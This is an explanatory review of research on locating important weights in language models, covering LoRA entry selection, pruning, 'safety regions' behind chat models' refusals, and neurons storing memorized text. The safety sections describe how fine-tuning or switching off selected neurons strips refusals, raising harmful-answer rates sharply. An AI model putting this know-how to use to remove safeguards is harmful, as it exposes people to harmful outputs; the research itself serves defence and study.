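### Choosing which weights to train

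Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. Beside each weight matrix W it adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes

Wx + BAx

A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the addition has no effect until training begins. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze A and trained only a fixed number of entries of B to test whether it matters which entries are trained.

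Sehanobish and Lovering ran about 50 examples through the model before training and recorded the gradient of each entry of B. Their two main scores were the size of the mean gradient and the diagonal Fisher, or mean squared gradient. Every entry of B starts at zero, so magnitude and weight times gradient can't rank them. A score that uses weight size must take it from the original matrix W. They tried one that multiplies the size of the original weights by the mean gradient. They call it Wanda, although the original Wanda uses the size of the input and no gradient. It gave inconsistent results across models, and they conclude that scores built on weight size do not reliably find the useful entries.

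They compared the two gradient scores with random selections under two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For the latter they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for ordinary LoRA, which trains all of A and B.

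| Training, test and model | Entries trained | Before training | Random | Mean gradient | Fisher | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, average of seven tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50,000 | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| Supervised, GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 | 31.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 50.7 |
| Reinforcement, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10,000 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
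| Reinforcement, GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 50,000 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Reinforcement, MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50,000 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

In most of the supervised experiments, random entries did nearly as well as selected ones. A researcher who ran only those experiments, without the random control, could easily have attributed the improvement to the score. Under reinforcement learning, the choice of entries sometimes determined whether the model learned at all. With 10,000 of about 20 million entries, the smallest Qwen model went from 9.5% to 64.2% on GSM8K with the mean-gradient selection, and learned nothing with a random one. But on the Llama model in the last row, random entries again came within a point of the best selection.

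Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how consistently gradients point in the same direction across training steps. On GSM8K with the smallest Qwen model, the cosine similarity between gradients at different steps was 0.87 in supervised training and 0.08 in reinforcement learning, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When gradients keep pointing the same way, the updates add up for almost any set of entries, but when they are nearly unrelated, the updates to most entries cancel and only entries with a consistent gradient change much.

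The explanation fits the mean-gradient score better than Fisher, because the mean-gradient score is higher when an entry's gradient keeps the same sign. An entry whose gradient is large but keeps changing sign gets a high Fisher score, yet selecting by Fisher worked about as well under reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that both scores may succeed because they favour the same kinds of matrix, mainly those that write results back into the model's main stream of information and those that carry the content attention passes between positions. However, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the mean-gradient selection reached 43.3% while the Fisher selection did no better than the untrained model.

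The kind of training also affected how much the selected entries changed relative to others. Sehanobish and Lovering measured the average squared change of the 10,000 top-scoring entries, which had the largest gradients before training, and of 10,000 random ones. The average for the top-scoring entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of the random ones under reinforcement learning, but only 0.24 to 0.46 times under supervised training.

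They did find that the top-scoring entries matter in a fully trained adapter. When they zeroed entries of B in such adapters, accuracy fell faster in Fisher order than in random order in all four cases they tested. The largest gap between the two was 12.2 percentage points, on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, where the whole adapter had added 21.6 points. On GSM8K with the same model, the adapter had added 5.7 points and the largest gap was 2.5 points.

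The scores predict where new learning will occur, not where the model stores existing knowledge, since every entry of B is zero when they are computed. Which entries score highest also depends on the random values in A, because each column of B multiplies one of the random mixtures of inputs that A produces. When Sehanobish and Lovering added noise as large as A, about half of the top 10,000 entries changed, although the favoured layers and types of matrix stayed much the same. The choice of data also mattered. Selections made with GSM8K and with MATH shared only about 30% of their top 10,000 entries, though that is hundreds of times more than expected by chance.

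It is also unclear how much new mathematics the smallest model learned. The main results list its GSM8K accuracy before training as 9.5%, but an appendix lists 44.5%. If the higher figure is closer to what the model could already do, much of the apparent gain came from getting it to use that ability.

### Why a good score may not locate knowledge

When a pruned model still works, another selection might have worked as well. For example, the Fisher selections for GSM8K and CMMLU overlap only slightly more than random halves would. When He and colleagues used only GSM8K problems to choose which half of each expert's neurons to keep, the model still answered 49.4% of the CMMLU questions correctly, compared with 60.7% for the intact model and 25% for guessing among four options. Choosing the neurons with matching data raised the score to 61.6%. Still, much of the model's ability to answer questions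 in Chinese survived in a half selected for English mathematics problems, so neither half can be the only place that supports this ability.

Deleting the top-scoring parts seems to give more direct evidence because it shows that the model needs them, but it doesn't show that they store the relevant knowledge. He et al. zeroed the twelve neurons, out of more than a million, with the highest Fisher scores on GSM8K. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.3% to 53.4%. The model therefore needs these neurons for GSM8K, but they may not hold its arithmetic.

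The damaged model's behavior suggests instead that the twelve neurons support long answers of any kind. About 31% of its answers copied or garbled the question, and 7.5% were empty. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 32.6% to 4.3%. The multiple-choice test probably suffered less because it needs only one letter. In the middle layers, attention to the first position in the text fell by about 70%. Language models often direct spare attention there, which seems to keep them stable while they write long passages. The researchers add that deleting other unusually active neurons might have had a similar effect, and they did not test equally active neurons with lower Fisher scores.

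Salim and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary pruning. When they removed 30% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and it largely lost the ability to produce output in a required format. Its accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests declined more slowly and was still more than half the original with 50% removed. Mathematics problems, alone or mixed with general text, were the best data for selecting what to keep, but retraining on general instructions restored more performance than retraining on mathematics problems, even on the mathematics test. The gains averaged only about one percentage point across all tests, but they suggest that some of the lost accuracy in mathematics came from the model no longer responding properly, in which case the deleted weights need not have stored mathematical knowledge.

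## Safety regions in chat models

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, even when all the training examples are harmless. If a small set of weights produced the refusals, a company could freeze those weights and let customers train the rest.

Several research groups have reported finding such a safety region. Li and colleagues tested four of these groups' methods by changing the harmful requests used to find the region. With three of the methods, the regions from different datasets mostly overlapped far more than chance would predict, but they clearly differed. With the fourth, Li and colleagues could not identify a region.

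### Four definitions of the region

Wei and colleagues select the individual weights that rank in the top few percent for refusals by SNIP or Wanda score, computed on 128 examples. They then remove the weights that also score high for ordinary instructions (the utility region). Their version of SNIP takes absolute values before averaging over examples, and their version of Wanda counts a weight's inputs only while the model is writing its answer.

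Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, select whole rows or columns of a matrix, which they call neurons. They estimate how much switching off each neuron would change the model's internal state. A neuron belongs to the region if the change exceeds a threshold for every harmful request in the dataset. They don't compare these changes with those for harmless requests, so the region also includes neurons that matter for any text.

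Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, look for the region in LoRA weights, the small matrices that LoRA adds to a frozen model. They start from two trained versions of these weights, a safer one (Wₐ) and a less safe one (W₀), and extrapolate beyond the safer one:

Wₑ = (1 + β)Wₐ − βW₀

With β = 0.9, the new weights lie almost as far beyond the safer version as that version lies from the less safe one. Yi and colleagues reduce these weights to the main directions needed to reproduce their outputs on refusals, then select the largest 20% of the entries. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the researchers copy the selected entries from Wₑ into the layers where fine-tuning changed those entries most.

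The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects consecutive layers in the middle of the model. It first looks for where the model's internal activity starts to differ between harmful and ordinary questions. It then adjusts the boundaries by multiplying the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counting how often the model refuses harmless but alarming-sounding questions such as "How to kill a Python process?"

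### Evidence that the regions matter

Li and colleagues set three criteria for a safety region: different sets of harmful requests should lead to the same region (convergent identifiability), changing the region should change how the model responds to harmful requests (reliability), and changing it should leave other abilities intact (locality).

Zhao and colleagues tested reliability and locality with a random control. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching off the selected neurons, about 0.5% of the total, raised the average rate of harmful answers from 4% to 87%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it to only 6%. Average accuracy on general knowledge and grade-school mathematics was 34.8% with the selected neurons off and 35.6% with the random ones off, so the damage was fairly specific to refusals.

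The evidence for locality is weaker for single weights. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so garbled text would count too. They measured general ability with six multiple-choice tests, which can miss damage to longer answers, as with the twelve neurons in the mixture-of-experts model. They also observe that deleting the top refusal weights without first excluding those in the utility region can leave a model unable to write grammatical text, which also stops it from refusing.

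### The same method on ten datasets

Li and colleagues found ten regions with each method except SafeLayer, one using the kind of data that the method's inventors had used and nine using new samples from a public collection of harmful requests. Every dataset covered several kinds of harm and was the same size as the original. They tested each method on three or four models with 2 to 13 billion weights, from families including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The table gives the overlap among all ten regions, as a range across models and, for SNIP and Wanda, across cut-offs.

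| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Yi and colleagues | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Adjacent layers | No consistent region | No consistent region |

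Li and colleagues describe these overlaps as low to moderate and conclude that current methods do not reliably find a stable region. That conclusion is fair if the claim being tested is that one fixed region exists, since such a region should produce an overlap close to 1. However, ten-way overlap is a strict measure, and for SNIP and Wanda the overlap expected by chance is practically zero.

In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the ten SNIP regions with a 1% cut-off had an overlap of 0.28. Every pair overlapped at least that much, so any two regions shared at least 44% of their weights, compared with 1% for random selections. Freezing one region would therefore protect a good part of any other, but could leave more than half of it unprotected.

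Each row of the table compares a method only with itself, so the results do not show whether different scores agree. Higher consistency also does not mean that a method is better. Ranking by magnitude alone would give a perfect overlap of 1, because it uses no data. Wanda's higher overlap may come largely from weight magnitude, which is one of the two factors in its score.

The LoRA results vary most, with an overlap of 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.39 on Llama-3-8B and 0.01 on Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues take the Mistral result as a sign of strong dependence on the data. But the method identifies the region in newly trained weights, and the datasets here had 2,000 examples, the same number that Yi and colleagues used for training. If Li and colleagues trained new LoRA weights on each dataset, they were comparing regions from ten different sets of weights, and the low overlap could partly reflect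 differences between training runs.

### Similar data give similar regions

The number of datasets can be a misleading measure of how thorough the test was. Li and colleagues used the neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, subtracted the utility region, and measured the overlap as they added datasets one at a time. When they started with the original dataset, adding the last new one reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to be converging. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7%.

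The final overlap is the same in both orders, but the last step differs in size. The nine new datasets came from one collection and were almost identical in average meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of their text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The original dataset came from elsewhere, and its overlap with each new dataset was at least 0.10 lower than the overlap between any two of the new datasets. The test was therefore closer to a test of two data sources than of ten, and the overlap might fall further with a third.

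Li and colleagues then used datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. For SNIP and Wanda they used five kinds, including drugs, cybercrime and violence. The more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more similar their regions were, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For the neuron method they used twelve kinds, and the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

The link is suggestive for Wanda but less certain for SNIP. Five datasets give only ten pairs, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat the SNIP correlations of 0.51 to 0.55 could be due to chance (p-values of 0.10 to 0.13). Still, the results fit the idea that a region found with requests about drugs is partly specific to that topic.

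### SafeLayer's two stages

The first stage of SafeLayer produced the most consistent result in the study. Li and colleagues ran 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions through each of four models and compared the internal states at every layer. In the early layers, a harmful and an ordinary question were about as similar as two ordinary ones. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the ordinary pairs, and this gap later levelled off. All ten sets of harmful questions produced the same pattern in nearly the same layers.

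This shows where the model begins to represent the two kinds of question differently, but not which layers cause a refusal. Such differences are easy to find. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Wei and colleagues could tell harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy using any one of about half of the 1,024 attention heads. Yet selecting the most accurate heads isolated safety less well than their own method did.

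Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is meant to determine the boundaries. The code for counting refusals was not available, so they wrote two replacements, one based on key phrases and one that used GPT-4 to classify each answer. GPT-4's classifications agreed closely with a human's on 100 answers per model. But neither replacement gave the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model, and the results for Llama 3 and Phi-3 did not match either.

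They also repeated the boundary search with two other sets of harmless questions that models tend to refuse. If the method worked as described, refusals would peak at the same upper boundary for every set of questions. Instead, they peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3. Differences in the counting code might explain the failure to match the published counts, but they cannot explain why the peaks moved, because Li and colleagues used one counting method throughout.

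### Overlap with ordinary abilities

The last column of the table shows how much of the agreement came from weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. The drop in overlap indicates this because the subtraction removes the same items from all ten regions. For example, suppose the ten neuron regions for Llama-2-7B-Chat contain 100 different neurons. An overlap of 0.62 means that 62 of them are in every region. For the overlap to fall to 0.16, the subtraction must remove at least 55 of those 62.

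At least 88% of the neurons common to all ten regions were therefore also in the utility region. The same calculation gives more than 80% for the other three models. For single weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 1% cut-offs for both regions, the minimum is about 66% for Wanda and 39% for SNIP. Most of the neurons that the neuron method finds consistently seem to be ones the model needs for any request.

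The subtraction itself may make the remaining region unstable. The utility region probably contains many of the highest-scoring items, so those left over would tend to lie closer to the cut-off, where small changes in the data can move an item in or out. Low overlap after the subtraction therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses different requests in different ways.

Wei and colleagues' results also show that the two regions overlap. In Llama-2-7B-chat, about half of the top 5% of weights for refusals were also in the top 5% for ordinary instructions, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This is unsurprising, since a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, and has to write a sentence to refuse.

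Shared weights can still contribute to safety. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the activity of MLP neurons before and after safety training. They then ran the original model, but gave the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, 3% to 6% of the total, the activity they had in the safety-trained model. This restored more than 90% of the safety improvement on their main test, while doing the same with the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. Neurons important for safety overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, but the two kinds of training made the shared neurons behave differently, which a list of their locations would not show.

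Chen and colleagues also report that their method finds essentially the same neurons in different random trials. This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, because repeating a random trial is a different test from changing the source of the harmful requests. Chen and colleagues did not search again using other requests, but they tested the neurons they had already found on two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs. Replacing the activity of those neurons achieved 71% to 82% of the improvement that full safety training brought. A region's effect can carry over to new data even if a fresh search on that data would select a somewhat different region. The version published at a conference in 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, again reports that about 5% of neurons can be identified consistently.

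In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions of weight change specific to safety, rather than individual weights. A direction can combine small changes to many weights, so it could be specific to safety even if no single weight was. They extracted the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions.

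Neither change lay along the safety directions more than along random ones. However, the part along the safety directions tended to affect both mathematical skill and harmfulness more than an equally large random part did. The difference was often small. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness on a 1–5 scale was 3.66 with the safety directions, and 3.55 and 3.56 with two kinds of random direction. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are effective for changing the model's behaviour in general and have no special connection to safety.

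In a second experiment, they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the safety directions, which reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. They also compared the main directions of the different changes. If safety had its own directions, safety training and harmful training should have overlapped most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite ways, but that pair never had the greatest overlap. Finally, they compared internal activity and found that it was sometimes less alike for two sets of harmful prompts than for harmful and ordinary prompts.

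These experiments rule out a simple filter that removes harmful learning and keeps useful learning, at least for the directions they tested. They don't show that safety and mathematics change the weights in the same way, because the overlap measure counts opposite changes along a direction as identical. As with the shared neurons, the important difference may be in how the model uses a direction, not which direction it uses.

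### SNIP against Wanda

Li and colleagues had SNIP and Wanda regions for the same models and datasets but did not compare the two. Yi and colleagues compared both scores with each other and with their own, but only within LoRA weights. They used each score to select 30% of the weights, and the overlap coefficient was always above 0.6. This coefficient is usually the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set. For two selections of equal size, 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.43, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, or to 0.31 after correcting for chance.

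That is moderate agreement, but it would be much stronger if the coefficient counted only weights that all three scores selected, since random selections would then share just 9%. The scores agreed better on which layers fine-tuning had damaged, with similarities often above 0.9. Yi and colleagues measured these similarities after exaggerating the effect of safety training, which they say makes the relevant weights stand out, so agreement might be lower in an ordinary chat model.

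The choice of score also affected how well the repair worked. After fine-tuning on data that included some harmful examples, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 56.6% of test requests. Copying weights from the safer version reduced this to 46.1% when Yi and colleagues chose the weights at random, 31.4% with Wanda, 30.1% with SNIP and 20.4% with their own score. SNIP and Wanda worked about equally well even though their selections may have differed considerably. Random selection achieved about 40% of SNIP's improvement, so part of the benefit came from copying weights from a safer model, regardless of which weights were chosen.

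Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest safety scores from Llama-2-13B-chat and tested it against attacks that manipulate how the model picks its words. The model became slightly more resistant when they scored the weights with SNIP, but less resistant when they used Wanda. In the 7-billion-weight version, deleting weights by either score had made the model slightly safer.

Broader descriptions of where safety resides also differ. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhao and colleagues place 77% of their safety neurons in the attention parts and find that the first several layers matter most. SafeLayer places safety in the middle layers. Wei and colleagues find safety easier to separate from ordinary ability in the MLP parts. These findings can all be true because each group selects something different by a different rule, but they do not establish which weights a company should freeze.

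### Whether freezing protects safety

Wei and colleagues tested freezing directly and found that it gave little protection. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights that scored highest for refusals. After training on 100 examples, the model answered 94% of harmful requests whether none or 48% of its weights were frozen. It still answered 89% when 67% were frozen, which is too large a share to call a small region. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, when the model answered 53% of harmful requests with no weights frozen, 34% with 48% frozen and 23% with 67% frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, though they did not trace any.

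Li and colleagues cite two studies with the opposite finding, the original SafeLayer paper and one by Zhao and colleagues. SafeLayer freezes entire adjacent layers, which might be harder to bypass than frozen weights scattered throughout the model. But the studies also differ in their data and amount of training, so the choice of region may not explain the disagreement.

In their main protection experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the safety neurons on refusals, rather than freezing them, and then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems. Without the refusal training, the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% to 41%. Training all the safety neurons beforehand reduced the final rate only to 38%, while training only those that do not also handle general text reduced it to 26%. For Mistral-7B, the three final rates were 79%, 72% and 41%. Zhao and colleagues attribute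 the remaining harm to a shortage of neurons that serve safety alone. They did not try the same procedure with random neurons, so it is uncertain how much the choice of neurons contributed.

Li and colleagues caution that their results concern the consistency of the methods and do not refute the effects others have demonstrated. They suggest that safety may be spread through the model and depend on the input, that a safety region may exist without a sharp boundary, or that other neurons may take over when a company freezes the selected ones. This last possibility would also explain why freezing failed for Wei and colleagues.

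Li and colleagues did not test whether the weights common to all ten regions protect safety better than any one region does. Studies of safety neurons in different languages are a partial parallel. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for two languages typically overlapped by less than 30% and concluded that each language has its own. For regions this small, though, even a 10% overlap would be about twenty times the chance level. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) studies the neurons that languages share. Suppressing them weakened safety in several less widely used languages at once, and training only those neurons improved it, so a small overlap between regions can still contain neurons that affect safety.

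## Finding neurons that store an injected sentence

None of the safety studies could check a region against a correct answer, because nobody knows which weights make a chat model refuse. For memorized text, Chang, Thomason and Jia created a known answer in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). They picked a small set of weights at random, trained only those weights on a new sentence, and tested whether five importance scores could find them. This was one of the first direct tests of such scores in language models. In the smallest model, the two best scores found about half of the right neurons.

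### The injection test

The test concerns the neurons in a model's MLP parts. Each neuron outputs a number, its activation h, and has a list of outgoing weights, its weight vector v. The layer adds up the neurons' contributions:

h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Chang and colleagues used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became prominent that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% of the vectors at random from all layers, and trained only those vectors on the sentence until the loss fell below 0.05. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of at least 95%.

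The sentence is known to be stored in the trained vectors. Chang and colleagues then scored every neuron on that sentence and selected the top 1% in each layer. Recall is the share of the trained neurons that this selection includes. They also repeated the whole test with 0.1% instead of 1%.

GPT-2 124M, the smallest model they used, has 36,864 of these neurons. A 1% injection therefore trains about 369 of them, and a random selection of the same size would include about four of the trained neurons.

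### The five scores

One-by-one removal switches off a single neuron, records how much the loss on the sentence rises, and repeats this for every neuron.

The activation score multiplies the average size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector. This is nearly the same as combining the Wanda scores of all the neuron's outgoing weights. The score needs no gradients, and later unlearning experiments also use it to choose what to change.

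Here, integrated gradients increases a layer's activations, rather than weights, from zero and divides the resulting change in the correct token's probability among the neurons.

The last two scores are learned masks, which Chang and colleagues adapted from pruning by giving each neuron a switch, instead of each weight. In the first, Slimming, a switch can take any value between 0 and 1, which doesn't match the final selection, where a neuron is either included or not. The second, Hard Concrete, uses random sampling during training to push the switches close to 0 or 1.

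The table gives recall in percent when the selection is as large as the injection.

| Score | GPT-2 124M, 1% injected | Pythia-6.9B, 1% injected | GPT-2 124M, 0.1% injected | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 36.8 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 39.9 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| One-by-one removal | 24.9 | not run | 54.1 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 12.8 | 53.5 | 29.3 |
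| Activation | 3.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removal was too slow for Pythia-6.9B, where it takes about 8.5 hours per passage on one GPU. Integrated gradients takes 43 minutes, Hard Concrete about a minute, Slimming 12 seconds and the activation score a third of a second.

All five scores beat chance, and the learned masks did best. Removal measures the exact effect of deleting each neuron, yet when the sentence was injected into 1% of neurons, removal found only half as many of the trained neurons as the masks did. Chang and colleagues credit the masks' success to considering many neurons at once. When hundreds of neurons store a sentence together, deleting any one of them may have little effect.

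The results for smaller injections fit this explanation. When the sentence was injected into only 0.1% of GPT-2 124M's neurons, or about 37, removal did nearly as well as the masks. In the larger GPT2-XL, where 0.1% is about 307 neurons, removal again did much worse, with a recall of 14.3% against 47.5% for Hard Concrete.

The ranking of the scores varied, however. Integrated gradients did better than the activation score on both Pythia models when the injection and selection were 1%, but worse on both when they were 0.1%. Which of the two masks did better also depended on the model.

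Chang and colleagues do not report how much the selections overlap, but their recall figures limit how large the overlap can be. On GPT-2 124M with 1% injected, about half of the neurons Hard Concrete selected were correct, compared with 3% of those the activation score selected. Even if Hard Concrete also selected every correct neuron the activation score found, and the activation score also selected every wrong neuron Hard Concrete picked, the two selections would still differ in about 46% of their neurons. The two masks have nearly equal recall, so they could have found the same half of the trained neurons or largely different halves.

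### What a recall of one half means

On GPT-2 124M, Hard Concrete found about 183 of the 369 trained neurons. It missed the other 186 and selected about as many that had not been trained on the sentence. The Jaccard index between the selected neurons and the trained neurons is about 0.33, far above the 0.005 expected by chance. But editing only the selected neurons would leave about half of the trained neurons unchanged, and about half of the edits would be to unrelated neurons.

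Selecting more neurons captures more of those that store the sentence, but also includes more that don't. When Hard Concrete selected 5% of the neurons, its recall rose to 87.4%, but more than four in five of the selected neurons were wrong.

Recall may also understate how well the scores work. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained vectors may contribute nothing to the memory, and a good score should leave those out. They suggest that this is less likely with the smaller injection, because the model has fewer vectors in which to store the sentence.

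The test also favours the scores because the injection spreads the trained vectors evenly over the layers and the selection takes the same fraction of neurons from each layer. When Chang and colleagues ranked all neurons together instead, recall was generally lower, because the scores tend to be higher in the bottom layers. For Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B, with 0.1% injected, recall fell from 46.4% to 28.7%. A researcher looking for naturally memorized text doesn't know how it is spread over the layers.

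The test also doesn't show whether a mask would select the same neurons if the method were run again. Chang and colleagues repeated the injection with different random vectors and recall barely changed, but that checks the test rather than the mask. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) compared the best masks from three training runs that differed only in their random seed. These masks selected individual weights rather than neurons, and targeted a set of related facts. On average, only 3.7% of the weights that appeared in any of the three masks appeared in all three. For three random masks of 5% each, the figure would be about 0.1%. The runs therefore agreed more than masks of that size would by chance, but no single run can have found the only weights that matter.

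Finally, even with a perfect list of neurons, deleting the injected sentence would also affect the model's other abilities. The trained vectors already had values that served those abilities before the injection, and switching off a neuron removes its old contribution along with the sentence.

### Deleting naturally memorized text

Text that a model memorized in ordinary training has no known location to compare with, so Chang and colleagues tested deletion instead. They collected 505 memorized passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. They gave each Pythia model the first 32 tokens of a passage and measured how many of the next 48 it predicted correctly, supplying the correct earlier tokens at each step. They then switched off the top-scoring neurons for that passage in every layer except the lowest and measured again.

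The next table shows the effect of deleting 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, or about 2,500. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5.24 on ordinary text before any deletion.

| Score | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages (points) | Rise in perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
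| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The random control shows that the scores found neurons the passages depend on. But even after the best deletion, the model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens, and it also lost an average of 14.7 points on other passages.

Hard Concrete has larger side effects partly because it erases more of the target. Switching off the 0.1% of neurons it selected lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and the other passages' by 3.8. Integrated gradients needed 0.5% of the neurons for a similar result, with drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. Hard Concrete needs fewer neurons here, but its balance between wanted and unwanted forgetting is about the same.

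Deleting neurons from GPT2-XL often made it worse at related text. Deleting those selected for one postal address made the model worse at other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another. Either the mask fails to isolate the neurons specific to a passage, or the model uses shared neurons for related passages, in which case no selection of whole neurons could remove one passage alone. Chang and colleagues leave the question open, and the injection test can't be used to decide between these explanations because each model received only one new sentence.

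The paper also reports that both tests rank the five scores in the same order. The tests broadly agree on how the masks compare with the other scores, but not on every pair. Integrated gradients beat the activation score in the deletion test on both Pythia models, whereas the activation score did better with 0.1% injected.

Results from later experiments with the same Pythia passages differ much more. In *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) counted the passages that the model could reproduce word for word. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) ran the same methods on Pythia and started from the same figure of 89.3% for the 6.9B model.

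| Score used for deletion, Pythia-6.9B | Passages still memorized, Sakarvadia and colleagues | Passages still memorized, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 7.1% | 30.3% |
| Hard Concrete | 13.7% | 87.6% |
| Slimming | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Differences in settings probably explain much of this. Sakarvadia and colleagues tuned the number of deletions for each method, and Chang and colleagues had already found that both masks were sensitive to such choices. Deletion with Hard Concrete raised perplexity from 19.5 to 27.0 in the earlier study but lowered it to 17.6 in the later one, so the later deletion was probably much milder. Whatever the cause, a ranking from one study is weak evidence about which score best locates memorized text.

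Sakarvadia and colleagues also tried to reduce the side effects directly with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns a mask over individual weights and adds a penalty for selecting weights that matter for other text. It left 6.5% of the passages memorized and raised perplexity only to 22.7. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, however, the same method left 86.7% memorized.

### From injected to naturally learned text

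An injected sentence may be easier to find than one a model learned in normal training. Boglioni and colleagues, who later injected personal data into known weights, point out that Chang and colleagues trained on the new sentence alone. In normal training, a passage shares the weights with everything else the model is learning.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) show that the kind of text matters too. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more that they repeated 128 times each. In some models the repeated stories were ordinary, and in others they had random strings of tokens attached. They then used pruning and integrated gradients to delete neurons and remove the repeated text. Removing the ordinary stories damaged the models' general ability more than removing the random strings did, and integrated gradients was highly effective only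 on the strings. Chang and colleagues injected normal English sentences, so their test avoids the problem of random text but not the problem of isolated training.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, made the training more realistic by inserting new passages into the ordinary training data of Pythia models. They then replaced parts of the model's internal state for the prompt with states from unrelated text, which changed only some of the memorized tokens. The model could apparently produce the others from its general knowledge of language, without storing them separately. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorized text is intertwined with general ability and does not reside in specific weights.

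A more recent study, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. It traced how Pythia models came to memorize passages during training and found the lower layers most involved. Changing a small set of influential weights, mostly in the lower attention and MLP layers, could remove the memorization. If that is typical, the injection test differs from natural learning in two more ways, since it spreads the sentence evenly over the layers and never uses the attention weights.

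The two findings are compatible if the weights that start a recitation differ from those that hold its content. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) proposes this as a hypothesis, in which the trigger is easy to disrupt and the content is stored throughout the model. Deleting the trigger would stop the model from reciting a passage, so the model would pass a deletion test even though most of the stored text remained.

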